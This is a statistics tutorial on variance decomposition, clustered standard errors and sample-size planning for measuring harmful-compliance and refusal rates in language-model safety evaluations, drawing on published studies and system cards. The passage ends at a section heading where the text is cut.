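# Variance decomposition and statistical power for planning safety evaluations

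## What a safety score estimates and why it varies

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model's answers to a set of requests show a behaviour that matters for safety, such as helping with a dangerous request. The result is usually a single percentage. Developers rely on it when deciding whether to release a model, and outside evaluators use it to compare models.

A model's percentage score on a safety test would change if researchers ran the test again, because a model that generates text by random sampling can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. The score would also change with different requests, different wording of the same requests, or a second model trained in the same way from a different random starting point. Variance decomposition splits this variation into parts, one for each source. Researchers can use these parts to work out how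 far to trust a score and to calculate the statistical power of a planned test, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists.

Suppose a team wants to know how often models made with its fine-tuning recipe (a procedure for further training an existing model) comply with harmful requests. The recipe fixes the data, method and settings but not the training seed, a random number that determines the initialisation or the order of the data, so each seed produces a different model. The team trains one model from one seed, writes 200 harmful requests (the items), puts each in one wording (the prompt variant) and samples 5 answers to each, for 1,000 answers in all. A judge, here another language model, labels each answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and the score is the average label. If the true rate, averaged over all the items, wordings and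 seeds the team might have used, is 20%, how far from 20% is the team's score likely to be?

### Variance, standard error and the 95% interval

Variance measures how widely values spread around their mean. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean. For example, if one answer in five is labeled 1 and the other four are labeled 0, the mean is 0.2. The 1s lie 0.8 above the mean and the 0s lie 0.2 below it, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.4.

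An average of many labels varies much less than a single label. If n labels are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one label divided by n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would have if the team repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh draws. For 1,000 independent answers, the standard error would be √(0.16/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

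A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. The multiplier is 1.96 because averages of many independent draws approximately follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The 95% means that if the team repeated the evaluation a hundred times and computed an interval each time, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Many published charts show bars of only one standard error on each side. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that these bars capture the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers tend to treat them as near certain.

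The team could report its score plus or minus 2.5 points only if its 1,000 answers were independent, and they are not. Each request was answered five times, and all the answers come from one model and one wording. If this model happens to be more compliant than models trained the same way from other seeds, the excess affects every answer, and more answers from the same model will not average it away.

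### Where the variation comes from

In a simple model of the evaluation, each label is the sum of the overall mean of 0.2, the effects of the item, the wording, and the training seed, two interactions, and a remainder for chance variation in the single answer. Each effect averages zero across the population it comes from, and its variance is the variance component of that source. The example uses the following illustrative components, which add up to the 0.16 computed above.

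| Source | What differs | Variance component | Draws in the team's run | Component divided by draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Some requests win compliance far more often than others | 0.06 | 200 | 0.0003 |
| Item by wording | A wording helps with some requests and hinders with others | 0.02 | 200 | 0.0001 |
| Item by seed | Models from different seeds give way on different requests | 0.01 | 200 | 0.00005 |
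| Wording | One wording raises or lowers compliance on all requests | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Training seed | One trained model is more or less compliant on all requests | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Answer sampling | The same model answers the same request differently | 0.0687 | 1,000 | 0.0000687 |
| Total | | 0.16 | | 0.00182 |

The last column shows each source's contribution to the variance of the score. Each component is divided by the number of separate draws the team made from that source, which reverses the order of importance. Wording and training seed together make up less than 1% of the variance of a single label but 71% of the variance of the score, because the team drew each of them only once. Answer sampling is the largest component for a single label, but it adds almost nothing to the variance of the score because the team drew a thousand answers.

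Two evaluations with the same average score can have different variance components. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in which a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. One task used word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on any single table question than on any single logic question, but their results varied more across table questions than across logic questions.

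Real evaluations have sources of variation that the example leaves out. The team uses the same judge throughout, but another judge might label some answers differently. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review post for the ICLR machine learning conference, lists two more sources, hardware nondeterminism and randomness in the test environment. Anthropic has seen pass rates in tests of AI agents fluctuate with the time of day, probably because its servers' response time varies with traffic, but it has not measured the effect.

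The layout of the experiment determines whether a researcher can separate the sources of variation. Two factors are crossed when every level of one is combined with every level of the other. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, crossed 141 items from a safety test with 5 wordings of the judge's instructions, 3 judges and 3 temperatures (the temperature sets how random a model's sampling is). Repeating every combination 8 times took 50,760 calls. Crossing lets a researcher detect interactions between factors. If each item is tested in only one wording, a researcher can't tell whether it gets compliance in every wording or only in that one.

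A factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs within just one level of the other. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), classifiers are nested in draws of the data. The researchers redrew their audit data 8 times and, for each draw, trained 8 classifiers from different random starts. To show how much the result changes with the data, they computed the interval from 8 averages, one for each draw. An interval that treated all 64 runs as independent would have been narrower by a factor of 2.1 at the median of their 1,120 experimental settings, with no new information to justify the added precision.

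Factors are also either random or fixed. A factor is random if its levels are a sample from a larger population and the researcher's claim is about that population. It is fixed if the claim is only about the levels in the experiment. Messing treats items as random because whoever built the benchmark could have drawn others, and the claim averages over these alternatives. He treats temperature as fixed because a researcher chooses it and there is no meaningful population of temperatures to sample from. Training seeds can be either, depending on the claim. The seed is fixed for a company about to release one particular model, but random for the team in the example, which wants to know about its recipe.

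### The right error bar depends on the claim

The estimand is the exact quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate, including what it generalises over. It determines which sources of variation a repeat of the evaluation would redraw, and the standard error is the square root of the sum of their variance contributions. The same 1,000 answers can therefore have quite different error bars under different estimands.

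| Claim about harmful compliance | What a repeat would redraw | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This trained model, these 200 items, this wording | Answers | 0.8 | ±1.6 |
| This trained model, similar items, this wording | Answers, items | 2.3 | ±4.5 |
| This trained model, similar items and wordings | Answers, items, wording | 3.0 | ±5.9 |
| The recipe, similar items, this wording | Answers, items, seed | 3.8 | ±7.4 |
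| The recipe, similar items and wordings | Answers, items, wording, seed | 4.3 | ±8.4 |

Each of these intervals is valid for the quantity it estimates, but the true values of those quantities differ, as do the interval widths. The recipe's true rate across all items and wordings is 20%, while the one model the team trained may have a true rate of 23% on its 200 items. It is a mistake to use the ±1.6 interval to support a claim about the recipe.

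The team can estimate only part of the table from its own data. The 0.8 comes from the spread among the five answers to each item, and the 2.3 comes from the spread among the 200 item averages. The team can't estimate any figure that involves variation across wordings or seeds, because it has only one draw of each. It would have to run more wordings and seeds, or use figures from a similar experiment.

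*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). The same distinction applies to rates of harmful compliance.

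In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy were about the same for each model, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they account for the selection of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. Most evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required extra assumptions.

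### Intervals that count only reruns

Errors in the other direction are more worrying for safety, and some developers' reports could lead readers to make them. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (2025), which describes pre-release tests of two models, gives 95% intervals for the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt. OpenAI computed these intervals with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data by repeatedly resampling the existing data. It resampled the model's attempts at each problem but kept the set of problems fixed. In the team's example, this procedure produces the ±1.6.

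OpenAI warns in the card that the method captures the randomness of repeated attempts but not all of the variation between problems, and that the intervals can be too narrow, especially when a model solves nearly all or nearly none of its few attempts at a problem. If a model fails all four attempts at a problem, every redraw of those attempts also contains four failures, so the problem adds nothing to the width of the interval, even if the model's real chance of success is one in ten.

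The card's warning covers only very small datasets, which is too narrow. For a claim about similar problems, adding problems shrinks the rerun-only interval and the correct interval at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays the same. In the example, the rerun-only interval is a little over a third as wide as the interval for similar items, whether the team has 200 items or 20,000. Readers of a system card surely want a claim about similar problems. OpenAI used these evaluations to decide whether the models had reached its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities, and a model's ability to help with a cyberattack matters beyond the particular exercises in the test.

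*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) makes a case for rerun-only intervals. It identifies two sources of variance, repeated attempts and the varying difficulty of the tasks, but resamples only the attempts because the distribution of difficulty is the same in all its experiments. This is reasonable for judging whether a modified agent does better on these tasks, because a hard task is hard for both versions of the agent. It does not justify extending the result to other tasks. A modification may help on some kinds of task and hurt on others, in which case the verdict depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

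*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how language models misuse remembered information about a user, takes the opposite approach. Its bootstrap resamples whole prompts, keeping answers to the same prompt together. The resulting intervals for the failure rates apply to similar prompts in the wider domain, under the paper's stated assumption that the prompts are independent draws and represent that domain.

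Few benchmarks choose their items in a way that justifies this assumption. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined space of tasks, either alone or with other methods. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. For such benchmarks, "similar items" means items that the same people would have collected in the same way. The interval is still far better than one based on reruns alone, but it cannot show that a whole category of harmful request is missing.

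Redrawing the items also misses variance from sources above the item level, such as the wording and the judge. Messing compared intervals computed from item averages, with a single wording and a single judge, against intervals that allowed for the choice of both. On his safety data, the simple standard error was 43% too small, and the simple nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, against 93% for the fuller ones. On ratings of political ideology, the simple intervals contained it 49% of the time. In his simulations, the problem grows as items are added. With 200 items, the team's interval of ±4.5 points would contain the recipe's true rate about 70% of the time. With 2,000 items, the interval narrows to ±1.4 points, but the wording and the seed still move the score as far from 20% as before, so the interval contains the true rate only about 30% of the time.

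### How often evaluators report error bars

Recent proposals for improvement start with Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, argued that evaluations are experiments and that their users had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. His central step was to treat the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen and infinite population of questions. From this he derived formulas for calculating standard errors, comparing models and planning tests. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) defines the quantity of interest as the average over a "question universe" rather than the observed average.

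Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024 and come from six leading conference venues, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), so most of them predate Miller's proposals, and the review excludes what AI companies publish on their own. In 2026, Messing examined six widely used benchmarks. Three, including the programming test SWE-bench, accounted for no source of variance. The other three accounted for the choice of items but not for wording or temperature.

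AI companies have begun to add error bars to their charts, but readers often cannot tell what the bars mean. Arawjo found that almost all the recent error bars he saw showed standard errors rather than 95% confidence intervals, often without a label. One set of results from Anthropic was labeled "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". This suggests that the bars are based on reruns of the same problems, but it doesn't specify whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what confidence level.

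## Items and repeated answers

Even with one trained model, one wording and one judge, the team's score varies with the choice of requests and with chance in the answers. Adding requests reduces the variation from both sources, but adding answers to the same requests reduces only the variation from chance. Repeated answers are therefore more useful when chance in the answers accounts for a larger share of the variance.

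### Splitting the variance

Let N be the number of items and K the number of answers to each item. Let p be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to a particular item. This probability differs between items, and its average over all the items the team might have written is μ, the model's true rate. A label Y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) differs from μ by

Y − μ = (p − μ) + (Y − p)

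The term p − μ depends only on which item the team drew, and Y − p depends only on chance in the single answer. To get the variance, square both sides and average. The cross term 2(p − μ)(Y − p) averages zero, because for any given item the labels average exactly p. This leaves the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

Var(p) is the between-item variance. The variance of a single 0-or-1 label is p(1 − p), so its average over items is the answer variance. If the team averages K independent answers to each item, the answer variance shrinks by a factor of K and the between-item variance stays the same. Averaging over N independently drawn items then divides both by N:

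Var(score) = (between-item variance + answer variance / K) / N

Miller derived this formula for language model evaluations. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) proved a version for 0-or-1 scores in *Beyond the Singular*. In that version, the variance between items and the variance in repeated answers always add up to μ(1 − μ), so for a given μ, more variance between items means less variance in the answers.

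In the running example, μ(1 − μ) is 0.16. The wording and training-seed components account for 0.0013 of this, but they add no variation within a run that uses one wording and one model. The remaining 0.1587 consists of the between-item variance (0.09) and the answer variance (0.0687). The between-item variance combines the components for items (0.06), item by wording (0.02) and item by seed (0.01), which the team can't tell apart with a single model and wording.

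### Diminishing returns from more answers

Miller works through a case in which p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, twice as large. Taking K answers per item instead of one multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

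In the running example the answer variance is only about three quarters of the between-item variance, so returns diminish sooner.

| Answers per item (K) | Total answers | Standard error, similar items (points) | Standard error, these 200 items only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.82 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.49 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.28 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2.16 | 0.41 |
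| Unlimited | | 2.12 | 0 |

For a claim about similar items, going from one answer per item to five narrows the interval by 19%. Going from five to twenty takes 3,000 more answers and narrows it by a further 5%. If the team had instead spread its 1,000 answers over 1,000 items, the standard error would have been 1.26 points. But new items usually cost more than new answers, so the best K also depends on the price of each. For a claim about these 200 items only, between-item variance does not contribute to the standard error, so quadrupling the number of answers always halves it.

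Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the limit on real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts, and an automatic judge tested every program. For each model they computed a ceiling, which is the variance of the score with one answer per item divided by its variance with unlimited answers. This ratio equals 1 + answer variance / between-item variance. The ceiling is 3 in Miller's example and 1.76 in the team's example. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. The gain is small because the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, on average.

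Zhang and colleagues found larger gains on some tests. They gave four open models four benchmarks and compared 50 sampled answers per question with one answer from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. Standard errors were between 9% and 50% lower with 50 answers. The largest drop, from 1.82 points to 0.91, was for Ministral 8B on MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning questions. The smallest, from 0.44 to 0.40, was for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,187 questions on many subjects. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and Zhou and colleagues at 0.3, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed, so a team can't use results from someone else's benchmark to determine how much repeated answers could reduce the standard error on its own.

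### Estimating both parts from K answers

With a single answer per item, the team can estimate the total variance but not how it divides between and within items. With two or more answers per item, the team can compute each item's average label, the variance of those averages, and the variance of the labels around their own item's average.

Both quantities are biased when K is small. The variance between items is too large because an average of five labels differs from the item's true p by chance, which adds to the spread. Suppose the model complied with every request with probability 0.2. The true between-item variance would be zero, but averages of five answers would still have a variance of 0.16/5 = 0.032. The variance within items is too small because the labels lie closer to their own average than to the true p. On average, the plain estimate is (K − 1)/K of the true value. Adding more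 items doesn't help, because every item has the same bias.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple correction. The correction term is the variance within each item (computed with a divisor of K), averaged over the items and divided by K − 1. Wang subtracts this term from the variance of the item averages and adds it to the average variance within items.

In the running example, the plain estimates would average 0.1037 between items and 0.0550 within items. Subtracting the correction of 0.0550/4, or 0.0137, from the first and adding it to the second restores the true values of 0.09 and 0.0687. Without the correction, the team would conclude that its standard error with 200 items could never fall below 2.28 points, when the true minimum is 2.12.

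The team needs the correction only for planning. The uncorrected variance of the item averages is the right input for the standard error of the existing score, because it includes the random variation in this run's answers. The standard error is √(0.1037/200), or 2.28 points. Miller's appendix corrects the answer variance by dividing by K − 1, but uses the uncorrected variance of the item averages as the between-item variance. That is safe for the large K he assumes but not for K = 2 or 3.

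Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 real answers to each problem from each of two models. Wang treated the variances in this collection as the true values, then drew five answers per problem and estimated the between-item variance of the difference between the two models. Without the correction, the typical error was 70% of the true value, even with 2,000 problems drawn from the 500 with replacement. Wang found that the correction was necessary to reduce the error to an acceptable level.

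The bias matters more for the difference between two similar models' scores than for a single score. The same problems are hard for similar models, so subtracting one score from the other leaves little between-item variance. The relative bias is the ratio of answer variance to between-item variance, divided by K. At K = 5, a ratio of 3.5 gives a bias of 70%, while the running example's ratio of 0.76 gives 15%.

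Some evaluators instead estimate the answer variance by running the whole test K times and taking the variance of the K scores. In Wang's simulation, with 100 items, five runs and a 50% success rate on every item, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of the one computed within items, because it uses only five scores, while the item-level method uses five answers to each of the 100 items.

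The scores of whole runs are still worth checking because they can show that answers are not independent. Zhang and colleagues report that the best and worst single runs of Llama 3.1 8B differed by 18.6 points on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Based on their standard errors, 50 runs would have spanned only about 3 points if the answers had been independent. Something probably affected an entire run, such as a changed setting or a software fault. The formula has no term for such effects, and an estimate computed within items would understate their influence on the score because it would spread them over the items.

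### Why a lower temperature does not remove the problem

At temperature 0 a model should give the same answer each time it gets the same request, which would eliminate the answer variance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to achieve this. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and at temperature 1 its probability of being right is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives the more probable answer, so probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0. The answer variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for one answer is 1/4 at both temperatures. More answers per item can reduce that total to 1/12 at temperature 1, but only more items will reduce it at temperature 0.

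Wang's measurements fit this account. In comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer randomness contributed more noise than differences between items at temperature 0.8, and the reverse was true at 0.2. The total noise was similar at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the probability of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 1 across items, Miller calculates an average score of 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The between-item variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that greedy decoding scored below the sampled average on MuSR (24.8% against 29.0%) and above it on IFEval, a test of following instructions (74.5% against 71.1%).

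Testing at temperature 0 can make a model look safer than it is in use. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it complies, and it complies with each harmful request 20% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it would refuse every request and score 0%, but users at temperature 1 would get a harmful answer one time in five. Safety evaluations should therefore run at the temperature used in deployment.

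Evaluators cannot freely choose the temperature on some recent models. Users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that the GPT-5 models they tried reject any temperature other than the default of 1. Braintrust, a company that makes evaluation software, says that GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature only with reasoning switched off. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting and that OpenRouter ignores it. An evaluator who sets that model's temperature to 0 through OpenRouter therefore gets ordinary random sampling and no error message.

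### When token probabilities can replace sampling

Reading the model's probabilities directly is a better way to remove the answer variance. If a multiple-choice question calls for a one-token answer, an evaluator can score the item as the probability of the token that counts as a success. This score is p itself, so the variance of the mean score is Var(p)/N, the same as with unlimited answers per item. In Miller's uniform example, one query per item gives the full two-thirds reduction in variance.

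The recorded probabilities vary slightly between repeated measurements. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which repeated measurements of the same token probabilities, on different models and graphics processors, had standard deviations below 0.05 in almost every case. These correspond to variances below 0.0025, compared with an answer variance of 0.0687 in the running example.

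The method works only if a known token determines the score and the model doesn't reason in text before answering. A multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge can meet these conditions, but the team's evaluation can't, because the judge has to read a whole answer to decide whether it is harmful. Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Reasoning models don't support them, according to an error message quoted by users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, also on OpenAI's forum, though one user still got some from GPT-5.1. Most tests of harmful compliance have to use repeated sampling.

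### How often refusals flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much refusals vary between repeated answers. Larsen put 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A sampling seed sets the random choices made while a model writes an answer and, unlike a training seed, does not change the model. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label flipped, meaning the answers did not all receive the same label.

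| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Labels flipped even when Larsen used greedy decoding (temperature 0). Llama gave identical text across all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the variation in text to small rounding differences when graphics processors handle requests in batches. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels on 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical.

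Some flips are between refusal and partial compliance. With two labels instead of three, the average flip rate over all 20 answers falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as harmful, and to 11.4% if it counts as a refusal. Stability also varies with the subject of the request. In a separate analysis of Llama with a different judge, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. The answer variance therefore depends on the mix of items in the test.

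To find out how many answers an evaluator needs, Larsen checked how often a smaller sample of Llama's answers gave the same majority label as all five answers at the same temperature. A single answer matched the five-answer label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The majority label from three answers matched it 99.7% and 94.8% of the time. These figures are somewhat too high because the five answers include the sampled ones. Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, and more at high temperatures.

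This recommendation suits an evaluator who wants to classify each request correctly. Estimating the overall rate doesn't necessarily need three answers per request. A single answer can put one request in the wrong class, but across many requests these errors cancel, and the average label is an unbiased estimate of the rate. Majority labels can make the estimate less accurate. If a model complies with every request 40% of the time, the majority label becomes more likely to be a refusal as K grows, and the measured rate falls towards zero.

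The flip rate is also a poor guide to the answer variance, because it grows with the number of answers. A request with a 5% chance of compliance has an answer variance of only 0.0475, but 20 answers to it will include at least one compliance 64% of the time.

### Average rates and hidden failures

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show that the right number of answers per prompt (K) depends on the estimand. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, first with 5 answers per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 0.63% in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least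 one unsafe answer rose from 84 to 290.

If a prompt has a probability p of producing an unsafe answer, the chance that at least one of K answers is unsafe is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 2%, the chance of seeing a failure is 10% with five answers and 95% with 150. The extra 145 answers add little to an estimate of the average rate, but an evaluator needs many of them to learn which requests can ever succeed. This matters because a determined attacker can ask again.

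Broadwater and Broadwater also tried to reduce the number of answers needed by predicting which prompts would fail. They trained a classifier on the first five answers and the prompt text, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top 10% of this ranking contained 25.4% of the failures that later appeared in the deeper run, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice.

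However, a search for rare failures requires a very accurate judge. The automatic judge agreed with a human rater on 80% of a sample of 200 answers. Even a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would have a 14% chance of flagging at least one of 150 harmless answers, so some of the newly discovered failures may be the judge's errors.

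## Clustered standard errors

The usual formula for a standard error treats the team's 1,000 labels as independent, but they come from five answers to each of 200 requests. If the first answer to a request is harmful, the second has about a 65% chance of being harmful, compared with 20% for an answer to a new request. The second answer therefore adds less information than an answer to a new request would. Statisticians call each group of related answers a cluster. Items can also form clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text or several requests from one template. A clustered standard error accounts for the similarity of scores within a cluster.

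### The formula

Let n be the total number of scores, s̄ their mean, and s(i,c) the i-th score in cluster c. The clustered variance of the mean is

Var(s̄) = (1/n²) × Σ_c [ Σ_i (s(i,c) − s̄) ]²

The inner sum adds up one cluster's deviations from the overall mean. The outer sum adds the squares of these totals over all clusters. Dividing by n² converts the variance of a total into the variance of an average, and its square root is the standard error.

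The ordinary formula squares each deviation and then adds the squares, while the clustered formula adds the deviations within each item before squaring. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and an item gets five harmful answers. Each deviation is 0.8, so the ordinary formula adds 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 and the clustered formula adds (5 × 0.8)² = 16. For an item with five harmless answers, the two contributions are 0.2 and 1. For an item with one harmful answer and four harmless ones, they are 0.8 and 0, because the deviations cancel. Items whose answers all agree therefore raise the clustered variance relative to the ordinary one, and items whose mean is close to the overall mean lower it.

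Miller expresses the same formula as the sum of the ordinary variance and a correction, which adds up the products of the deviations for every pair of scores in a cluster. When all clusters are the same size, the team would get the same result by averaging the five scores for each item and treating the 200 averages as its data. Clusters of different sizes require the full formula.

### The design effect

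A short derivation gives the size of the correction when all clusters are the same size. Let there be N clusters of m scores each, let σ² be the variance of a single score, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which is the share of that variance that lies between clusters. ρ is also the correlation between two scores in the same cluster, because they share only the between-cluster component.

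The total of the m scores in a cluster has m variance terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ²:

Var(cluster total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent clusters contribute N of these. Dividing by n², where n = Nm, gives

Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance from the ordinary formula. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so clustering leaves the variance unchanged, and it rises to m when ρ is 1, where each cluster counts as a single observation.

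In the running example, the between-item variance is 0.09 out of a total of 0.1587, so the intraclass correlation is 0.567. With five answers per item, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.567, or 3.27. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.26 points. Multiplying by √3.27 gives 2.28 points, so the 95% interval widens from ±2.5 points to ±4.5. For a claim about similar items, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 306 independent ones.

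Sampling more answers per item makes the pooled standard error less accurate. With 20 answers per item, it falls to 0.63 points, while the correct standard error is 2.16. An evaluator who pools could make the error bar arbitrarily narrow by repeating the same 200 requests.

### Measured cases

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM presents each school mathematics problem in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

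| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension tests.

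Even a small intraclass correlation can matter when clusters are large. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each, and estimated a prompt-level correlation of about 0.022. The estimate pools 18 models whose refusal rates run from 0.1% to 94.6%, so differences between models leave only a small share of the variance to prompts. But each prompt has about 90 answers across those models, so the design effect for a plain average of all the answers would be 1 + 89 × 0.022, or almost 3. An evaluator planning five answers per prompt from a single model should not use 0.022, because one model's answers to the same prompt usually agree far more closely, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' programming tests.

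Chat logs can need a much bigger correction. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs to estimate whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message. In one set of 29,936 conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points. Treating conversations as independent would have given an interval of roughly 6 to 10 points. Clustering by user made the standard error 6.55 times larger, so the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. The 10,130 users averaged only three conversations each, so equal clusters could have raised the standard error by a factor of at most 1.7. Most of the increase must come from some users contributing many conversations or carrying large weights in the estimate.

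Clustering also weakens conclusions from tests that find no harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the true rate of harm is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of finding no harmful responses below 5%, and that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, meets this requirement. The calculation assumes approximately independent trials. If the 520 prompts came in groups of four similar requests with an intraclass correlation of 0.25, the design effect would be 1.75. They would then provide roughly as much information as 297 independent prompts, slightly fewer than the 299 required.

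### Prompt rates and answer rates

Reports sometimes avoid the problem of repeated answers by counting prompts instead. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023, reports that 4 of 328 harmful prompts (1.2%) were flagged after five answers each. This count doesn't determine the rate of harmful answers. If one harmful answer is enough to flag a prompt, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 answers could be harmful, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%.

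The design effect also depends on the missing number of harmful answers per flagged prompt. If all five answers to each flagged prompt were harmful, the intraclass correlation would be 1, and the 1,640 answers would carry as much information as 328 independent ones. If each flagged prompt had a single harmful answer, the correlation would be about zero, and pooling the answers would not understate the standard error. Readers can calculate both rates and both standard errors if a report gives the number of harmful answers for each prompt.

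### Choosing the cluster

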